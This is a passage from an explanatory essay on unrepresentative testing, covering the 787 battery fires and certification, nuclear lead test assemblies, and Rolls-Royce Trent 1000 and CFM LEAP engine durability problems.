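On 14 January 2014 one of the redesigned batteries failed on a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita. According to preliminary information, one cell overheated and vented, and a new steel enclosure around the battery held the electrolyte.

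### One nail, one battery

In the November 2006 test, GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through the case of one cell in a fully charged battery. The nail pierced and shorted the foils, and the cell grew hot and vented smoke. The neighbouring cells warmed up but did not vent.

Boeing concluded from this result and the record of similar cells that an internal short circuit would produce only smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could remove. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA, explains that Boeing's certification plan therefore included no test of an internal short circuit. The FAA approved the plan in January 2007.

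Internal short circuits are so rare that a trial might run for hundreds of thousands of hours without one. A nail test lets engineers cause a short and watch what follows. But in the 2006 test, the battery and its surroundings differed from those in the aircraft in several ways.

The test battery was a preproduction unit whose safety vents were arranged differently from those in the final design. In 2009 the makers also added seals to the battery case, after electrolyte leaked in two other tests. GS Yuasa ran the nail test at a temperature typical of the equipment bay in flight, which Boeing later measured at 10 to 15°C, although the battery was approved for temperatures up to 70°C.

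The 2006 battery also had no connections to an aircraft, so it lacked the ground wire that runs from the battery case to a network of conductors in a 787's fuselage. Older airliners use their aluminium structure as the conductor, but the 787's fuselage is made of composite material.

A single test also doesn't show how much results vary between batteries. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa told investigators that there had been other nail tests of whole batteries, but the NTSB could not obtain any documents about them.

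GS Yuasa's formal qualification tests could not show whether a thermal runaway would spread, because none of them drove a cell into runaway. At 70°C, the company short-circuited the battery's terminals from outside, overcharged one battery for 25 hours and drained another to zero volts.

### The nail test repeated

After the failures, UL pushed nails into two production batteries for the NTSB, and the Japan Transport Safety Board tested three more. The table shows their results next to the original result.

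| Test | Ground wire | Starting temperature | Spread to other cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | Typical of the bay in flight | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70°C | Yes |
| UL for the NTSB | Yes | 11 to 14°C | No, but there was arcing |
| UL for the NTSB | No | 70°C | Yes, to every cell |

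The two Japanese tests at 30°C come closest to isolating the effect of the ground wire. The runaway spread with the wire connected, but the damage stayed in one cell without it, as in 2006. The comparison is imperfect because the grounded batteries were also connected to a charger.

The Japan Transport Safety Board used these tests to work out what had very likely happened at Takamatsu:

1. Cell 6 overheated, probably because of an internal short circuit, and swelled.
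2. It melted the insulation around it and touched the brace bar, a metal bar that helps to hold the cells in place.
3. The cell's steel case was at about 23 volts, because the electrolyte inside was in contact with it. The brace bar was connected to the grounded battery case, so the contact completed a circuit and a large current flowed.
4. The current produced electric arcs inside the battery, and these helped the runaway to spread.

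If the battery case is not grounded, step 3 does not complete the circuit, which would explain why the 2006 test ended so mildly. The Takamatsu battery's ground wire had also melted through, as expected after a large current.

The American results fit this account less well. In UL's grounded test, the pierced cell arced against the case, and part of it welded to the brace bar. The ground wire melted through within thirty seconds of the cell's venting, but no other cell went into thermal runaway. In the ungrounded test at 70°C, every cell went into thermal runaway, with no sign of arcing between the cells and the case.

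Arcing was therefore not enough to spread the runaway in a cool battery, and the runaway spread in a hot battery without arcing. UL changed both the temperature and the wiring between its two tests, so we cannot tell from them how much each mattered. The grounded battery in UL's test had only one path to ground. In the aircraft, current can also escape through the signal wires' shielding and the mounting rails, so it might flow for longer.

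In the Boston battery, thermal runaway spread and the case arced, both probably at an ordinary bay temperature. The NTSB acknowledged that each of its two tests had matched only one aspect of this failure.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, took part in the American investigation and raised a more basic objection. In comments that the NTSB printed with its report, the BEA argued that nobody had established whether the arcing at Boston began before or during the overheating. If the arcing came first, a nail test does not begin with the event that started the failure.

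A representative test in 2006 would probably have shown that the damage could spread. It spread in both of the Japanese tests that came closest to the aircraft's wiring. One test might not have been enough, since the runaway stayed in a single cell when UL tested a cool, grounded battery, but a handful of grounded tests across the approved temperature range would have had a good chance of showing the problem. Repeating the original test at the same temperature, still without a ground wire, would probably have kept producing the same reassuring result.

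### An estimate from industrial cells

The nail test was meant to show what would happen after a short circuit. Boeing also had to estimate how often a cell would vent. It had set a limit that the battery emit smoke or gas less than once in 10 million flight hours.

No 787 was in service yet, so GS Yuasa used the record of about 14,000 large lithium-ion cells it had made for industrial customers. It reported that none had failed. GS Yuasa used a statistical method to estimate a failure rate for the 787's cells from this record, and Boeing used that rate to estimate that a battery would vent about once in 10 million flight hours.

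GS Yuasa argued that a cell's failure rate depends mainly on its mechanical design and manufacture, and these were similar for the two products. The chemistry differed somewhat, but the company expected this to affect what happened in a failure, not how often failures occurred. The NTSB accepted that the statistical method was normal practice for parts under similar stresses, but it found no documented analysis of whether the stresses were similar. For example, an industrial cell does not go through the pressure changes of a climb to cruising altitude, and it may be charged and discharged differently.

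Fifty 787s had flown 51,662 hours in service by the day of the Takamatsu failure. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the total was less than 250,000 hours at the time of the Narita failure.

| Period | Events | Flight hours | Events per 100,000 hours | Multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 16 January 2013 | 2 | 51,662 | 3.9 | 390 |
| To 14 January 2014 | 3 | Under 250,000 | At least 1.2 | At least 120 |

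The multiples compare the estimate with failures per aircraft. The NTSB gives the estimate as a rate "for the 787 battery", but each aircraft has two batteries. If Boeing meant the rate for one battery, the multiples halve to about 190 and 60.

The true rate is uncertain because there were only three events. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.25 to 3.5 events per 100,000 flight hours. Even the low end is 25 times the estimate, or 12 times if the estimate was for one battery. If the estimate had been right for the whole aircraft, the chance of three or more events in 250,000 hours would have been about 1 in 400,000.

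A more cautious confidence level would not have corrected GS Yuasa's estimate. If the company worked at the common 60% level, switching to 95% would have raised the estimate 3.3 times, from 0.92 divided by the hours run to 3.0 divided by the hours run. The higher estimate would have exceeded Boeing's limit for smoke, which might have prompted more questions, but it would still have been about 36 times too low.

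The number of industrial cells was probably not the main problem either. To support a rate of 1 in 10 million with 60% confidence, GS Yuasa would have needed about 9.2 million battery hours without a failure. At eight cells per battery, that is about 74 million cell hours, which the 14,000 cells would have reached after running for about seven months each. If they had failed as often as the 787's cells later did, about 55 of them would have vented in that time.

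On these assumptions, chance cannot plausibly explain why the industrial cells had no reported failures. Either those cells differed from the 787's in a way that made them less likely to fail, or customers had failures that GS Yuasa did not hear about. The Japan Transport Safety Board judged that basing the failure rate on similar batteries was probably inappropriate.

### Six thousand hours of flight tests

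Boeing also flew the 787 for about 6,000 hours in tests. These flights put the battery through real climbs with real wiring and a real charger, which was much closer to airline service than the conditions an industrial cell faced. Some flights may have used an earlier battery design, because the 787 first flew in December 2009 and the last redesign before the failures did not complete its qualification tests until June 2010.

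Even if its hours had been fully representative, the trial was far too small to be likely to reveal the defect. At 1.2 events per 100,000 hours, 6,000 hours would produce 0.07 events on average, so the chance of seeing none is 93%. At the higher rate of January 2013, the chance is still 79%. Boeing would have needed 250,000 hours for a 95% chance of at least one event at the lower rate, about as many as the whole fleet flew before the third failure.

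As part of the investigation, Boeing flew an instrumented 787 to study the battery's surroundings, but this flight did not reproduce the failures either. The battery and charger worked normally, and no temperature or vibration reading exceeded the design requirements.

### The failures of 2006 and 2009

Batteries had failed during development, however. On 6 November 2006, the same month as the nail test, one caught fire at Securaplane, the American company that made the charger. The battery had been in use for about 14 months, and engineers had been charging it for a test. Its monitoring unit, which should have signalled the charger to stop, was not connected directly to the charger.

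The Japan Transport Safety Board attributes this fire to overcharging caused by the missing connection. The NTSB says the cause was unknown, but that investigators at the time suspected an internal short circuit in one cell, followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. In response, GS Yuasa and Thales added a contactor (a switch that could disconnect the battery) and a second circuit board to stop abnormal charging.

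On 7 July 2009 another battery vented in a laboratory where engineers were testing the 787's entire electrical system. Only one cell failed this time. Boeing and its suppliers concluded that repeated deep discharges and fast recharging had probably caused an internal short circuit. The Japan Transport Safety Board explains that copper may have dissolved into the electrolyte during the deep discharges. The companies changed the design so that a battery could not be recharged after such a discharge and only the main battery's own charger could charge it.

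The companies' handling of these events can reasonably be defended. In both cases they found a charging fault and removed it, and engineers do not normally count a failure against a product after they have fixed its cause. The charging protection may well have worked, too, since the NTSB found no sign that the Boston battery had been overcharged or drained too far.

The defence is weaker for the 2006 fire. Its cause was uncertain, but one suspected sequence began with an internal short circuit. Boeing's safety assessment still listed overcharging as the only known way for a battery to vent with fire. Boeing added strict protection against overcharging and continued to assume that an internal short circuit would cause only smoke. The two redesigns made it harder for a charging fault to damage a cell, but did not include a test of how a damaged cell would affect its neighbours in the aircraft.

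The runaway in the 2009 failure did not spread, which seemed to support Boeing. At the NTSB's hearing, a Boeing representative cited the failure, along with the nail test and the qualification tests, as a case where the damage had stayed in one cell. The board replied that the laboratory had not designed the test to examine spread, so the outcome was weak evidence of what would happen under other conditions.

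The failure-rate estimate included neither event. Boeing dated its safety assessment 16 September 2009, ten weeks after the July failure, but the assessment still relied on industrial cells that had never failed. The development batteries had certainly run for far less than 10 million hours, which would take one battery more than 1,100 years. Two ventings in a small number of these batteries were a reason to doubt such a low failure rate, even though engineers could fairly exclude a failure that they had fully explained. Boeing and its suppliers too readily discounted the evidence that an internal short circuit could lead to fire.

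### Was it the cold?

All three aircraft were based in Tokyo, and all three batteries failed in January. Tokyo had the coldest winters of any city where airlines based the 787. At the time of the Narita failure, less than a third of the world's 787s were based in Japan. If the base made no difference and all aircraft flew equally often, the chance that all three failures would involve aircraft based in Japan would be less than 1 in 27.

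The pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence, because investigators looked for it after the failures. Aircraft based in Japan also had other things in common, such as their routes and delivery dates. Two of the three failures involved the same airline.

A plausible mechanism starts with charging a lithium-ion cell in the cold. Lithium can then collect as metal on the surface of the copper foil's coating instead of entering the coating. The metal can grow into fine branches that eventually pierce the separator.

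The laboratory evidence was mixed. TIAX, an American battery research company, charged a cell from the Boston aircraft's undamaged main battery twenty times at 0°C, at the highest current and voltage the system allowed. It found 61 clusters of silvery deposits, mostly beside wrinkles in the foil. TIAX saw no deposits on small samples of the same kind of foil, even at low temperature, which suggests that the wrinkles mattered more than the cold alone. UL also saw signs of lithium in a cell charged at 0°C, but not in one charged at −18°C.

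The BEA disputed whether the deposits were lithium metal, because the US Navy's chemical analysis had found lithium together with components of the electrolyte. It also pointed out that GS Yuasa had run more than a hundred cold charging cycles without seeing any lithium metal.

UL found another possible effect of cold when it repeatedly drew the heavy current needed to start the APU. In one battery, a rivet that carried current out of a cell reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the separator. The resistance at that joint had risen to 74.5 milliohms from about 0.03, the usual value in other cells. The cells also produced more waste heat when they were cold.

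The BEA objected that UL had drawn up to 24 kilowatts, when the specification allowed 18. Thales had found no damage when it stayed within that limit. The NTSB replied in its report that UL had based the test on the design requirement at the time of certification and had not exceeded it.

The boards also reached different conclusions. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought low temperatures during overnight stays had possibly contributed to the short circuits. The NTSB ruled out the aircraft's environmental conditions as the cause at Boston, although it had been worried enough about cold to order the tests. Boeing did not object to a precaution and was already revising the limits for charging at low temperature.

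Manufacturing defects were the other main suspected cause. GS Yuasa wound the foils on a round core and then flattened them, partly by hand, which can wrinkle them. The NTSB scanned forty cells from five batteries and found wrinkled or separated windings in every one. Factory scans could not reliably show such wrinkles or small metal particles, and inspectors rejected fewer than 1% of cells.

If all cells had wrinkles, wrinkles alone cannot explain why only two of the roughly 800 cells then in service started a runaway in January 2013. Something else must have contributed, such as cold, a particularly bad wrinkle or a metal particle. TIAX found no foreign metal in samples from cell 6 of the Boston battery, but the heat had destroyed most of the evidence. Neither board could establish what had caused the short circuits.

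This uncertainty makes it hard to say what a better trial would have been. If cold nights were essential to the failures, test flights from a warm base would have been unrepresentative as well as too few. If a rare manufacturing defect was enough by itself, more test flights would have been equally useful anywhere.

### Design and oversight

The NTSB found that, in the Boston fire, an internal short circuit had led to a thermal runaway that spread. It concluded that the incident happened because Boeing had not required a design that limited the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA had not noticed this during certification. It did not present the fire mainly as a failure of testing.

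On this view, Boeing could have avoided the fire without a representative nail test by assuming that the runaway might spread and building the battery to contain it. Draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was following recommended this approach. Where engineers could not fully justify an important assumption, they were supposed to build extra caution into the analysis or the design.

Boeing's safety assessment relied on an unstated assumption that a runaway would stay in one cell, so nobody who reviewed the assessment had to defend that assumption. Boeing's specification for its suppliers included no requirement for how the battery should perform with one cell in runaway. GS Yuasa had put insulation and gaps between the cells, but without such a requirement, no qualification test had to check whether they worked.

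The FAA had seen part of the risk in 2007, when it issued nine special conditions for the 787's lithium-ion batteries because the existing rules did not cover their particular dangers. One condition required a design that prevented "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". Boeing and FAA representatives later testified that they had thought only overcharging could cause such an increase. No certification document linked each condition to the assumptions and tests that were supposed to satisfy it. The NTSB thought such links would probably have exposed the missing test.

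Research from outside aviation might have helped. The NTSB noted that by 2000, researchers on an American hybrid-car programme had shown that an internal short circuit could cause thermal runaway that could spread to other cells. They had also found that this could lead to smoke and fire in several cell and battery designs. The FAA relied mainly on Boeing's expertise and did not consult these researchers.

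Thales audited GS Yuasa twice before the Boston fire but did not identify the problems in how workers made the cells. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had audited the company.

A joint FAA and Boeing review in March 2014 was more favourable. It found that the 787 "was soundly designed" and met its intended level of safety, and that both organisations had effective ways of finding and correcting problems. However, it recommended that Boeing make sure its suppliers understood their responsibilities. The review covered the design and manufacture of the whole aircraft, so it does not directly contradict the findings about the battery.

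The design explanation and the test explanation partly depend on each other. The nail test gave Boeing's engineers a reason not to design for a spreading runaway, because it seemed to show that one would not happen. A better test would have removed that reason. But the design explanation places the error earlier, in the decision to let one development test settle the question when a wrong answer might lead to a fire in flight. It also covers cases in which even a representative test happens to end well, as UL's cool, grounded test did.

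### Containing a runaway

Boeing's redesign did not depend on knowing why the cells had shorted. It had three aims, which the FAA made mandatory in April 2013:

- To make the failure of one cell less likely, Boeing insulated each cell electrically, narrowed the range of voltages over which the battery operated, improved drainage and tightened factory tests.
- To stop a failure from spreading, it added insulation between the cells and vents in the battery case.
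- To protect the aircraft if every cell failed, it put the battery in a sealed steel enclosure with a titanium duct that carries smoke and gas outside.

The enclosure went beyond what the special conditions required. At Narita in 2014, only one cell vented, and the enclosure contained what it released. This is encouraging, but one event is not enough to determine which of the changes mattered most, and some thermal runaways had also stayed within one cell in tests of the old battery.

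The rate of venting also seems to have dropped. The fleet had two events in its first 51,662 flight hours and one in at most about 198,000 hours after that. But even if the redesign had not changed the rate, there would have been about a one in nine chance of at least two of the three events falling in the first period. The later rate, about one event in 200,000 flight hours, is still some fifty times the original estimate.

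### Testing the battery as installed

In May 2014 the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop a test in which engineers force one cell into thermal runaway, with the battery installed as it is in the aircraft and under the conditions that produce the most severe outcome. The maker would have to show that the installation prevented harm from fire, electrolyte and debris. The NTSB also recommended that the FAA then require this test for every new aircraft design with a permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion battery.

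The test's wiring and mounting have to be representative, because comparing grounded and ungrounded batteries had shown that they could change the result. Temperature and other conditions should be as harsh as any the battery might meet, because a battery can pass a test under average conditions by luck.

The test results also depend on how engineers start the runaway. UL compared driving a nail into a single cell, denting its case without piercing it, and heating it with a small pad. The highest temperature at the same point on the case ranged from about 240 to 375°C across the tests, and the heating pad produced the hottest cells. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to work with battery experts on which methods best imitate a real internal short circuit. It also wanted independent experts to advise on other new technology from early in each certification programme.

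Some versions of the Boeing 737 and 777 and the Airbus A380 that were already flying also had permanently installed lithium-ion batteries. Their makers had to meet the same special conditions as Boeing did for the 787, but each had agreed with the FAA on its own methods of meeting them. The NTSB recommended reviewing those methods and requiring more tests where necessary.

The Japan Transport Safety Board made similar requests in September 2014. It asked the FAA to instruct manufacturers to test equipment in conditions that simulate actual flight operations. It also asked the FAA to review the failure rate estimated for the 787's battery, and to review whether the technical standards, which already covered temperature and humidity, properly reproduced an aircraft's electrical environment.

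The FAA first responded in August 2014, when it began revising DO-311, the industry standard for rechargeable lithium batteries in aircraft. The standard dated from 2008, and Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa had belonged to the committee that wrote it. The revised standard was to include a test with one cell in thermal runaway. Until the revision was ready, the FAA would tell each applicant individually which tests and analyses it would accept. It also began to survey the batteries it had already approved.

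The NTSB called this response acceptable but kept its recommendations open. It was concerned that DO-311 applied to the battery as a separate unit, so a manufacturer might pass the new test without accounting for the effects of the surrounding aircraft.

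## 2010s to 2026: nuclear fuel and jet engines first used in easier conditions

The licences of American nuclear plants keep the first copies of a new fuel out of the hardest conditions in the reactor. No similar rule made the nail test on the 787's battery milder than airline service. Jet engines have no such rule either, but the air at a test stand in Cincinnati contains far less dust than the air over Dubai.

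### The rule for new nuclear fuel

Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which are bundles of long metal rods filled with uranium pellets. Metal frames called spacer grids hold the rods apart so that water can flow between them and carry away the heat. Before a plant fills its core with a new design, it usually runs a few lead test assemblies among the older fuel for several years. Engineers inspect these test assemblies between periods of operation and later cut up some of the rods in a shielded laboratory.

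Many American plants have the same clause about lead test assemblies in their technical specifications, the operating limits attached to a licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains the clause in a letter, *Clarification of Regulatory Path for Lead Test Assemblies* (2019). The clause lets a plant load a "limited number of lead test assemblies that have not completed representative testing", provided they go "in nonlimiting core regions". All other fuel must first have been shown, by tests or approved calculations, to meet every safety requirement. Lead test assemblies are exempt because their purpose is to supply the missing data. The NRC uses "representative testing" to mean tests that fully establish how the irradiated material behaves, whether or not the test conditions match those of later use.

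A position in the core is limiting if the fuel there comes closest to a safety limit, such as a maximum temperature. To call a position non-limiting, the plant must show that the new features will keep more thermal and mechanical margin than the fuel around them, in normal operation and the accidents the safety analysis covers. In practice, the new fuel runs at lower power. Clifford, a senior NRC adviser, reports in the slides *Accident Tolerant Fuel Lead Test Assemblies* that past programmes held the new fuel's peak heat output per length of rod to 90–95% of the highest in the core.

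According to the NRC, trials have ranged from a few rods to eight assemblies, and American cores hold between 121 and 800 assemblies. Eight assemblies are therefore at most 7% of a core. Clifford explains that the number should be small enough that, if the new fuel fails, operators can detect the failure and respond, the core stays coolable, and any release of radioactivity after an accident stays within legal limits.

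### What a cool position cannot show

Suppose a new rod material corrodes quickly only above 97% of the core's peak heat output. Lead test assemblies held to 95% would miss the defect however long the trial ran. (The threshold is invented.)

Tests in a cool position probably understate deposits, because metal particles in the water tend to settle on the hottest rods, where water boils at the surface. A few new assemblies also affect the flow of water differently from a full core of them. If a new grid resists the flow more than the old one, some water moves sideways into the neighbouring assemblies. Once every assembly has the new grid, the water has no easier path to take, and the flow through the whole core falls.

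How much a fuel assembly vibrates depends on its position and on the individual reactor. In 1993 the NRC blamed several fuel failures partly on mixing different designs in one core. Liparulo (1993), in *Comments on NRC Information Notice 93-82*, disagreed on behalf of Westinghouse, which made the fuel. He wrote that at two plants, flowing water had made assemblies of one design vibrate until their grids wore through the rods, but that this had not happened at other plants with the same fuel and similar operating histories. He attributed 40 leaking rods at a third plant, Wolf Creek in Kansas, mainly to sideways currents in that reactor. Westinghouse had a commercial interest in rejecting the NRC's explanation, but if Liparulo was right, a successful trial in one reactor may not show how the fuel will perform in another.

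He also noted that the vibration was more likely beside the baffle, the metal wall around the core. A 1982 NRC notice describes another problem there, in which water jetted through gaps between the baffle plates and damaged nearby rods. The rod almost in line with the gap was the most vulnerable. Fuel at the edge of a core can therefore vibrate badly even though it usually runs cooler than fuel further in.

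Testing a fuel in several reactors reduces the risk of judging it by conditions peculiar to one plant. NRC's *Lead Test Assemblies*, a list last updated in June 2024, names seven American plants that had loaded fuel with coated rods since 2018. But three makers supplied that fuel, two of them to three plants each and the third to only one.

### South Ukraine: good trial assemblies, damaged reloads

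At the South Ukraine nuclear plant, which American rules don't cover, six trial assemblies did well before full reloads had problems. Westinghouse supplied the six in 2005 for reactor 3, where the rest of the fuel was Russian. According to a 2015 article in Nuclear Engineering International, engineers examined them after each of their four cycles (the periods between refuellings) and found they performed as expected. A conference paper, *Performance of the Westinghouse WWER-1000 fuel design* (2011), reported "full compatibility" with the other fuel and the handling equipment.

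By then the plant had begun loading a modified design in much larger numbers.

| | Lead test assemblies | Reload assemblies |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded | 6 in 2005 | 42 in 2010, 84 in 2011 |
| Reactors | Unit 3 | Units 2 and 3 |
| Spacer grids | Original material | New material in 13 of 16, to absorb fewer neutrons |
| Frame | One attachment of each kind at each grid | A second attachment, for stiffness |
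| Factory | Columbia, South Carolina | Västerås, Sweden |

Inspectors found scratches and rub marks on several reload assemblies during refuelling in 2012, and some had damaged grids. No fuel rods were breached, and most of the suspect assemblies could return to use without repair. The Ukrainian regulator still refused to approve any more fresh fuel of that design.

*Operation Experience of Westinghouse Nuclear Fuel at Ukrainian NPPs* (Zuyok, Rud and colleagues, 2024) notes that the reactor's hexagonal assemblies stand only about a millimetre apart. The Russian assemblies were stiffer than Westinghouse's, and many had bent. When a crane moved a Westinghouse assembly past a bent neighbour, the two could catch and put more sideways load on the grids than they could bear. *Westinghouse Fuel Assemblies Performance after Operation in South-Ukraine NPP Mixed Core* (Abdullayev, Kulish and colleagues,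 2013) reports that the damage was to the outer straps of zirconium-alloy grids. The Kyiv Post reported an official explanation that the assemblies had structural defects. Both accounts can be true, since the grids were too weak for use in this reactor.

The six lead assemblies were unrepresentative because their grids differed from those of the reload design. But six assemblies of the reload design might also have come through undamaged. The published accounts date the trouble to 2012, after the first 42 reload assemblies had been through one refuelling. If one loading in twenty damaged a grid, there would be a 29% chance that six assemblies loaded four times each would all avoid damage, rising to 79% if the rate were one in a hundred. A better trial would have put the new assemblies beside the most bent Russian ones, or pushed an assembly past a bent dummy outside the reactor.

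This was mechanical damage during handling, so it does not show that a cool position hid a defect. It is harder to find a documented case where the position alone hid one.

Westinghouse thickened the outer straps, made the grids from a nickel alloy, narrowed them by a quarter of a millimetre and rounded or bevelled the edges that could catch. The plant also changed the order in which it loaded assemblies. It loaded the first batch of the new design in March 2015 without damage, and by 2018 reactor 3 ran entirely on Westinghouse fuel. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when Westinghouse returned to the Czech plant at Temelín in 2019, it again began with six lead test assemblies, this time modified to suit the fuel already there.

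### The Trent 1000 and polluted air

An airliner's engines meet whatever air hangs over the airports it uses. Local conditions can therefore matter to engines, as cold nights in Tokyo may have mattered to the 787's batteries. The Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, one of two engine types on the 787, began to lose blades from its intermediate-pressure turbine in October 2015. The mechanism is corrosion fatigue:

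1. Contaminants in the air react with the hot metal of the blade, a process called sulphidation.
2. The corrosion starts a crack in the shank, the part of the blade that fits into the turbine disc.
3. Repeated flights make the crack grow.
4. The blade breaks, most likely during take-off or climb, when the stresses are highest.

On 5 December 2017 the pilots of an Air New Zealand 787 shut down an engine after leaving Auckland for Tokyo with 282 people on board. The next day another of the airline's 787s turned back on its way to Buenos Aires. Both aircraft landed safely. The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's *Interim report AO-2017-009* (2018) counts six earlier blade failures worldwide, and all eight failures, including these two, happened during take-off or climb.

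Rolls-Royce was already replacing the blades but could not modify every engine at once, so it built a computer model to predict when each engine had to come off its aircraft. The model combined fatigue theory, examinations of corroded blades, and each engine's operating and environmental history. Engineers set each limit by subtracting a safety margin from the predicted life, and shortened the limits further for particular airlines. In April 2017 European regulators made these limits compulsory.

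The two New Zealand engines failed after 1,545 and 1,453 flights, up to 12%, or about 200 flights, earlier than they would have been removed under the model. Although the method tracked engines individually, it did not correctly account for the effect of local conditions. Rolls-Royce then shortened the limits for the engines it had not yet modified.

These two lives are not regional averages, and the model's predictions for corroded engines are not the life Rolls-Royce expected when it designed the blade. Rolls-Royce does acknowledge, in its illustrated guide *Trent 1000 durability*, that some parts wore out sooner than expected, partly because of air pollution over particular airports. It also told the New Zealand investigators that the combination of environment and operation might be specific to each airline.

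Dominic Horwood, a Rolls-Royce executive, told AIN (2019), an aviation news service, that the company had not seen these problems on earlier engines, and he attributed the difference to this engine's detailed design. Polluted air seems to have exposed a weakness that earlier designs did not share. If so, the good record of those designs was a poor guide to how the new blade would perform, even at the same airports.

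A few early engines flying from the most polluted airports would probably not have broken a blade, since only eight engines in the whole fleet did in just over two years. But regularly taking those early engines apart might have revealed corrosion long before a blade failed. A faster schedule on a test stand would have helped less because, as with the Aloha airliner's glued joints, engineers can repeat the loads quickly but must find another way to reproduce the chemical attack. Both New Zealand aircraft dated from 2014, so their engines may have had roughly three to four years to corrode.

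Unplanned groundings of Trent 1000 aircraft cost about £450 million in one year, according to The Engineer. Turbine corrosion may account for only part of this, because the engine's compressor blades also cracked. Rolls-Royce redesigned the turbine blade with a different alloy and a better protective coating. FlightGlobal reports that the company had fitted the new blade across virtually the whole operational fleet by July 2020, so few original blades can have remained in service by 2026.

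### The LEAP and fine dust

The LEAP jet engine has powered airliners for about ten years. The LEAP-1A flies on the Airbus A320neo and the LEAP-1B on the Boeing 737 MAX. CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and the French firm Safran, makes the engine.

The first blades behind the combustion chamber work in gas hot enough to damage their metal, so cooler air flows through small passages inside them and out over the surface. Fine dust can block these passages or melt onto the blades, making them run hotter and wear out sooner. GE Aerospace says complaints from customers, particularly in the Middle East, led CFM to study the problem.

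Dust shortens the time an engine can stay on an aircraft between workshop visits. In response, CFM International developed a durability kit for the high-pressure turbine, with a new first-stage blade, new fixed vanes in front of it and a new support for the vanes. American regulators certified the kit for the LEAP-1A in December 2024. By November 2025, CFM had shipped more than 1,200 kits and was fitting them to all new and overhauled LEAP-1As.

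The LEAP-1B's durability kit came later. In *CFM secures certification for LEAP-1B durability upgrades* (2026), CFM International announced American and European approval of the kit on 18 July 2026 and predicted that it would double time on wing in places such as the Middle East and India. Full production is due in early 2027. According to AIN's *CFM Certifies Leap 1B Engine Durability Kits To Boost Time on Wing* (2026), CFM also expected to finish approval of a separate fuel-nozzle cooling system in the second half of 2026.

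The claimed doubling is CFM's forecast for the LEAP-1B, since airlines had not yet flown the kit long enough to confirm it. It implies that the original turbine lasts about half as long in those regions as CFM now thinks possible. The forecast doesn't include a life in hours or a comparison of how long the original turbine lasts in dusty air and elsewhere.

A maker could miss this kind of wear by inspecting only engines flown in clean air. Suppose a turbine lasts 4,000 flights in dusty air and 10,000 in clean air, and each engine makes five flights a day. After two years, or about 3,650 flights, an engine in the dusty Gulf is almost worn out, while fifty engines in Europe's cleaner air still look healthy and will for years. The maker would learn more about dust damage by taking apart the Gulf engine than by inspecting all fifty in Europe.

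A representative trial for dust can be small because dust wears every engine that takes in enough of it, whereas only a few of the Trent 1000's turbine blades broke. If one or two LEAP engines had flown in regular Gulf service long enough to wear, engineers who took them apart would probably have found the problem.

### Testing engines with dust

GE Aerospace now tests for this wear on the ground, using a rig that blows a controlled amount of dust into an engine with high-pressure air. The company developed its own mixture of particles, fine enough to hang in the air. One of its engineers told the company's news site that the aim was to imitate a place like Dubai, where an engine takes in microscopic particles over years of service.

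The engineers call their method "turn on, turn off". They first try to turn the problem on by reproducing the damage that airlines have found, then change the design until the damage no longer appears. They run some engines with dust, others without it, and others with improved parts, for thousands of simulated flights. The engines without dust are a comparison group, so that the engineers do not blame dust for ordinary wear.

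The method works only if the rig produces the same damage as airline service, through the same process. If the rig blocks different cooling holes or wears the blade in a different place, a part that survives the rig may still fail in Dubai. Concentrating years of dust into weeks could also change how it builds up. To check the rig, engineers need worn parts returned by airlines. They can then adjust the dust and running conditions until the rig's parts resemble the returned ones.

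CFM has tested the LEAP kit through more than 17,000 dust cycles, which would be over nine years of service for an engine making five flights a day. The tests provide substantial evidence about the kind of dust used in the rig, but less about other kinds. Dust varies in its minerals, and a mixture designed to copy Dubai's air may not behave like dust from northern India.

Lessons from the GEnx, a larger GE engine, helped CFM improve the LEAP faster, according to GE Aerospace. CFM has since started dust testing earlier in development than it ever had before. GE Aerospace's *Dust ingestion testing for CFM RISE program begins* (2025) reports tests on turbine blades for RISE, a programme to develop technology for a future engine. CFM can now use what it learned from worn parts of older models to look for dust damage before any airline has the engine.

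Dust tests do not detect manufacturing defects. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney disclosed that some discs in its geared turbofan, a rival to the LEAP, had been made with contaminated metal powder and could crack early. A lead engine with clean discs would not have revealed the contamination, even after extensive running in dust. Pratt & Whitney would have had to test or inspect discs from the affected production to find it.

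### Protecting lead units and learning from them

Using lead units in easier conditions first limits the harm they can do, but also makes them less likely to reveal a defect. Suppose a new fuel has a defect that causes 20% of assemblies to fail in demanding positions and 4% in mild ones. A plant tries eight assemblies. If any fails, the maker corrects the design; if none fails, the plant then puts 30 in demanding positions.

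| Position of the eight trial assemblies | Expected failures in the trial | Chance that none fails | Expected failures, trial and reload together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.3 | 72% | 4.6 |
| Demanding | 1.6 | 17% | 2.6 |

The mild trial leads to fewer failures at first but more in total, because it is more likely to miss the defect. In these invented figures, every failure counts equally. A regulator may reasonably care more about avoiding one serious accident with an unfamiliar fuel than about avoiding several leaking rods, and would then prefer the mild position.

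In 1981 the NRC let the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania run four lead assemblies, although part of the safety analysis went beyond the approved method. It reasoned that there were only four assemblies and that they would run at much lower power than the rest of the core, and it judged that the benefits of the trial would outweigh the small risk.

Plants can also make a trial harder in stages. The NRC allows the number of lead assemblies to grow as evidence accumulates. World Nuclear News' *US lab begins post-irradiation studies on high-burnup fuel* describes lead assemblies that went back into a reactor for an extra cycle, which took them past the NRC's usual limit on how much energy fuel may produce. Such a trial can reveal age-related defects before the rest of the fleet reaches the same point.

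For fuel meant to run at higher power, Clifford suggests that it may be wise to use a more limiting position and push the assemblies to their target power or beyond. The plant would then need a licence amendment and would have to show reasonable assurance that the fuel was safe there. Some of the data needed to show this can come from research reactors built for testing.

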